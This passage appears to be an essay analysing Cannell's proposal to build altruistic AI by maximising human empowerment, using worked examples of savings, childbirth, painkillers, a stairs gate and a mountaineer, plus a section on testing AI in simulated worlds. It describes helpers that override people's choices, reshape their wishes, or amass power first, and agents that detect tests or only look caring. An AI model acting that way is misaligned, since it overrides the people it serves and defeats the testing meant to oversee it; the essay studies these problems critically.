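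He starts from instrumental convergence but goes further than the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which covers most but not all reward functions. He claims that for a wide class of goals, the best plan for gaining power becomes nearly the same as the best plan for achieving the person's actual goal as the discount factor approaches 1.

If so, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design. Both would predict possible futures and score them by empowerment, but the selfish AI would use its own empowerment and the altruistic AI would use other people's. Cannell says this must be true unless powerful agents do not converge on seeking power, approximate empowerment is not useful for building advanced AI, or advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others. One commenter replied that the claim and all three exceptions could be false.

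Cannell acknowledges that people might be unable to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by what it said or did, because both would begin by gathering power for themselves. The altruistic AI would do so because power would help it to help others.

### Choices that use up options

In a comment on Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner objects that an AI that only wants him to be powerful does not care what he wants the power for. It would prefer that he save his money rather than spend it, and would have a reason to turn him into someone who wants power for its own sake. He compares people's values to rivers that run into one ocean, where you can no longer tell which river the water came from.

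Cannell agrees that his objective favours saving. He suggests using empowerment for the long term and a learned model of the person's values for the short term, which is why his title says "almost". He also expects that a very capable AI would itself gain more by creating wealth than by changing the person.

His claim that the two plans converge misses a difference at the end. A person saving for a house and a helper that maximises that person's options will both follow a plan of saving for years. Once there is enough money and the person wants to buy the house, the helper will still try to keep saving.

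Myers and colleagues describe a similar conflict. A family with a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants a helper that stops families from having children. Suppose a couple can choose among eight holidays a year without a child and four with one. While they can still have a child, they have 12 combinations of holiday and family size to choose from each year, or 3.58 bits. Once they have the child, they have four, or 2 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the helper's total reward is 35.8 if the couple put off the decision forever and 21.6 if they have a child this year. The helper therefore has a reason to keep them able to have a child but discourage them from having one.

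The result changes if the helper also counts the child, but it still doesn't depend on the couple's wishes. Suppose the child has 2 bits. If the helper adds up everyone's bits and treats the couple as one person, the yearly total rises from 3.58 bits to 4, so the helper favours a birth. Under the weighting that Heitzig and Potham propose, with ξ = 1, each added person lowers the total, which falls from 3.58 bits to 1. Cannell notes that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction, and he expects this problem to fade as the group widens.

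Preserving people's options could also be a constraint on a helper that pursues another goal. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that people's long-term power must not fall below its starting level, though they warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. For this couple, the rule would forbid having the child.

Another commenter on Cannell's post had considered a research project on human empowerment but dropped it, partly because people sometimes want to commit themselves and accept the consequences. The commenter's examples are a tourist who takes a submarine trip and an environmentalist who volunteers to be tied to a tree in protest. The commenter sees the same problem in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, where the helper kept the lander hovering when the weight on empowerment was too high.

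Cannell replied that the game is too short to show the long-term effect. In a more realistic version, a hovering lander would run out of fuel and crash, while its crew could live for years after a safe landing. Suppose hovering gives 3 bits a step for ten steps and then nothing, while landing gives 1 bit a step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 19.5 bits for hovering and 10 for landing. With a factor of 0.99, it is 28.7 for hovering and 100 for landing.

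This reply works when refusing to commit eventually leaves people with fewer options. But a couple who never have a child can still choose from eight holidays, and people who don't spend their savings can still spend them later. In those cases, a more patient helper has no more reason to let people commit than a less patient one.

The hardest case in the comments is a person who wants to die. JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if someone decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell answers that an AI serving only that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, which he sees as an advantage. He argues that most people who want to die would rather be free of their suffering if they could. Another commenter points out that several countries permit euthanasia and considers it the moral choice in some situations.

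### Suffering that leaves options intact

None of the objectives for helpers contains a term for pain or comfort, so pain affects a helper's choices only when it limits what the patient can do. Suppose a patient in pain can do any of eight things in an afternoon, which is 3 bits of empowerment. A painkiller would end the pain but leave the patient too drowsy to do more than four of them, or 2 bits. A helper rewarded for the patient's options would withhold the drug. It would give the drug if the pain were bad enough to leave the patient only two options, or 1 bit.

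One commenter on Cannell's post argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that maximised their empowerment would pursue different goals from theirs. Cannell responds that evolution produced fun because it leads to empowerment, and that the learned model of short-term values can cover the rest.

In an earlier post, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he concedes more, writing that the suffering of people and animals seems to go beyond what empowerment can explain. He cites suicide as evidence, since an agent driven purely by empowerment would never choose it. If he is right, even a helper with better estimates of empowerment would need a separate measure of suffering.

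The number of options an agent has is a poor guide to its welfare when it can do very little. The commenter who raised fun and suffering also asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and has no answer. Under the 2005 definition, a turtle with five possible actions has at most 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step, however much anyone spends. Once the turtle can move freely, a helper that looks one step ahead gains nothing by keeping it warm and fed, unless cold or hunger would stop it from moving.

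### A gate by the stairs

Danger is different from discomfort because an accident can destroy options. Suppose a toddler is playing near a staircase and the helper controls the gate. With the gate closed, the toddler has 2 bits at every step. If the helper opens it for one step, the toddler has 3 bits during that step, followed by a 20% chance of a fall that leaves it with no options for good. If it does not fall, the gate closes and it has 2 bits a step again. With γ for the helper's discount factor, the totals are:

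Closed: 2 / (1 − γ)

Open for one step: 3 + 0.8 · γ · 2 / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Gate stays closed | Gate opens for one step | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.6 | Opens the gate |
| 0.9 | 20 | 17.4 | Keeps it closed |

An impatient helper, with a discount factor below about 0.71, opens the gate and accepts a one-in-five chance of a catastrophic fall to give the toddler one extra bit of empowerment. A more patient helper keeps the gate shut, but only to protect the toddler's options. If the fall hurt but did no lasting damage, the patient helper would open the gate too, because opening it would earn 21 and keeping it shut would earn 20.

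More generally, the helper opens the gate when the chance of a permanent fall is below (1 − γ) / 2γ. This limit is 5.6% when the discount factor γ is 0.9, 0.5% when it is 0.99 and 0.05% when it is 0.999. An adult whose chance of a serious fall is one in ten thousand gets through in all three cases, so a good estimate of skill is enough for ordinary stairs.

It is not enough for an adult who chooses a real risk. Suppose a mountaineer wants to attempt a climb with a 1% chance of death, and the numbers are otherwise the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, the helper earns 199 by allowing the climb and 200 by preventing it, so it prevents the climb. The calculation does not account for the mountaineer's understanding of the danger or years of wanting to make this climb. Cannell's argument relies on discount factors close to 1, and as the factor approaches 1, the risk the helper will tolerate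 approaches zero.

Heitzig and Potham expect their helper to make a similar trade-off before it gives people the means to harm themselves. They expect it to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because it puts extra weight on those with the least power.

The result also depends on whether the helper expects the toddler to learn. If the helper ignores learning, it keeps the gate closed. But suppose a toddler who takes one step on the stairs without falling learns to use them safely, and has 3 bits a step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the gate now scores 24.6, compared with 20 for keeping it closed, even with a 20% chance of a permanent fall. In this version, the helper treats that terrible risk as worthwhile and opens the gate at every discount factor.

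A parent would avoid both outcomes by holding the toddler's hand. If the helper can do the same and reduce the chance of a fall to 1%, opening the gate for one step earns 20.8 compared with 20, even if the toddler learns nothing. A more capable helper can therefore offer the toddler both safety and practice. But it may be unable to make the mountain safer, and then its extra capability only makes it easier to prevent the climb.

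### Telling the toddler from the mountaineer

If holding the toddler's hand were impossible but the toddler had only a 1% chance of falling, the toddler's numbers would be the same as the mountaineer's. To treat the two differently, a helper would need information about something other than risk and options.

An agent's response to danger is one clue to whether it needs more options. A mountaineer who understands the risk turns back in a storm, whereas a toddler may head for the stairs however many steps there are. A helper could look for this difference in recorded behaviour without knowing either agent's goal.

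The helper could also check whether the wish lasts. The confirmation that Heitzig and Potham describe catches slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not poorly considered requests, since a toddler will press the same button again when asked to confirm. A request that someone repeats over several months, after hearing what could go wrong, is better evidence of a considered choice.

Parents often rely on what the child will think later, since most adults are glad that somebody closed the gate when they were small. Cannell appeals instead to an earlier self. He argues that if a brain tumour makes a man suicidal, an AI should follow the wishes the man had before the tumour. A toddler has no earlier, more competent self, and its later self is a risky guide because the helper can influence what that self wants. One commenter describes an AI that spends Monday making a person hungrier for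 power, so that from Tuesday the person acquires more resources. The person might approve of the change afterwards, and the commenter does not see how the empowerment formula would reject it.

All these checks require the helper to learn what the person understands and wants, which rewarding it for widening options was supposed to make unnecessary. The commenter with the submarine example considers a helper that widens options until it detects that someone intends to commit, then infers the goal and helps with it. The commenter expects this design to cause many other problems. Another commenter proposes that the AI ask people whether they want help before giving it. Asking suits the mountaineer, but a toddler cannot give informed consent, so the helper still has to know which kind of person it is helping.

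### What a test of care would measure

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes testing altruism in simulated worlds. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox (simulation sandbox) is a closed world for testing AI designs. The simplest simbox could be a text game run by a language model. *Blog post review* (2022), on the blog Bayesian Investor, calls the proposal potentially important but says many readers probably gave up before reaching its best parts.

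Designers would steer the agents into situations where one agent's choice affects others, and human panels would score those choices. The agents would not know that anyone was judging them, so they could not behave well just for the score. For the same reason, Cannell wants to avoid worlds whose religions promise a reward after death for kindness. He expects the agents to start out seeking power for themselves and become altruistic as they develop, so he calls for many tests along the way.

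In the final test, one agent acquires overwhelming magical powers, which stand in for advanced technology. It can give up its own life to revive the other agents and empower them permanently, or it can keep power over the world to their detriment. This choice could reveal that an agent is selfish. But a helper that cared only about other agents' options would pass, even if it had left them in pain or kept them from every commitment they wanted to make.

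Another proposal in the same post comes closer to measuring care. After several worlds have run, the other agents, living or dead, look at the results and choose which world they would prefer to live in. An agent that had many options but was in constant pain could choose a different world. In a gridworld, the researcher writes the helped agent's reward function, so they can calculate which helper's world that agent would prefer. The calculation should use the agent's initial preferences, in case the helper has changed them.

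The post reports no experiments. A gridworld version could begin with boards on which good care and a large number of reachable states come apart:

| Aspect of care | Change to the board | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Some cells hurt the helped agent without slowing it down | Time spent on those cells |
| Commitment | The goal is behind a one-way door, in a smaller room | How often the agent gets there |
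| Understanding of risk | Two agents face the same risk, but only one responds when it increases | How often the helper stops each agent |
| Learning | The helped agent improves with practice, and the helper later disappears | How well the agent does alone |

A helper rewarded for the states the agent can reach has no reason to keep it off the painful cells, but does have a reason to block the one-way door. Franzmeyer and colleagues' blocked corridor tested commitment less severely, because the helped agent could walk back out.

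These measures can conflict. A helper that prevents every fall may do well on comfort and badly on learning, so combining the measures into a single score would require deciding how much each one counts. Human judges could instead weigh each case, as in Cannell's proposal. However, if researchers keep choosing the designs that the judges score highest, they may end up with helpers that only look caring.

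The tests would also have to cover helpers of different strengths, since a helper that can catch a falling toddler faces a different choice from one that can only close a gate. Strong helpers are harder to test. Cannell warns that an AI that has absorbed much of the internet could realise it is in a simulation, which would spoil the results. He would therefore raise his agents in worlds without modern technology, which rules out helpers built on ordinary language models, because these learn from internet text. A commenter on *Blog post review* hopes that developers can limit an AI's capabilities and rate of learning enough to keep it contained during tests, but the full-strength helper might behave differently from the limited version tested.
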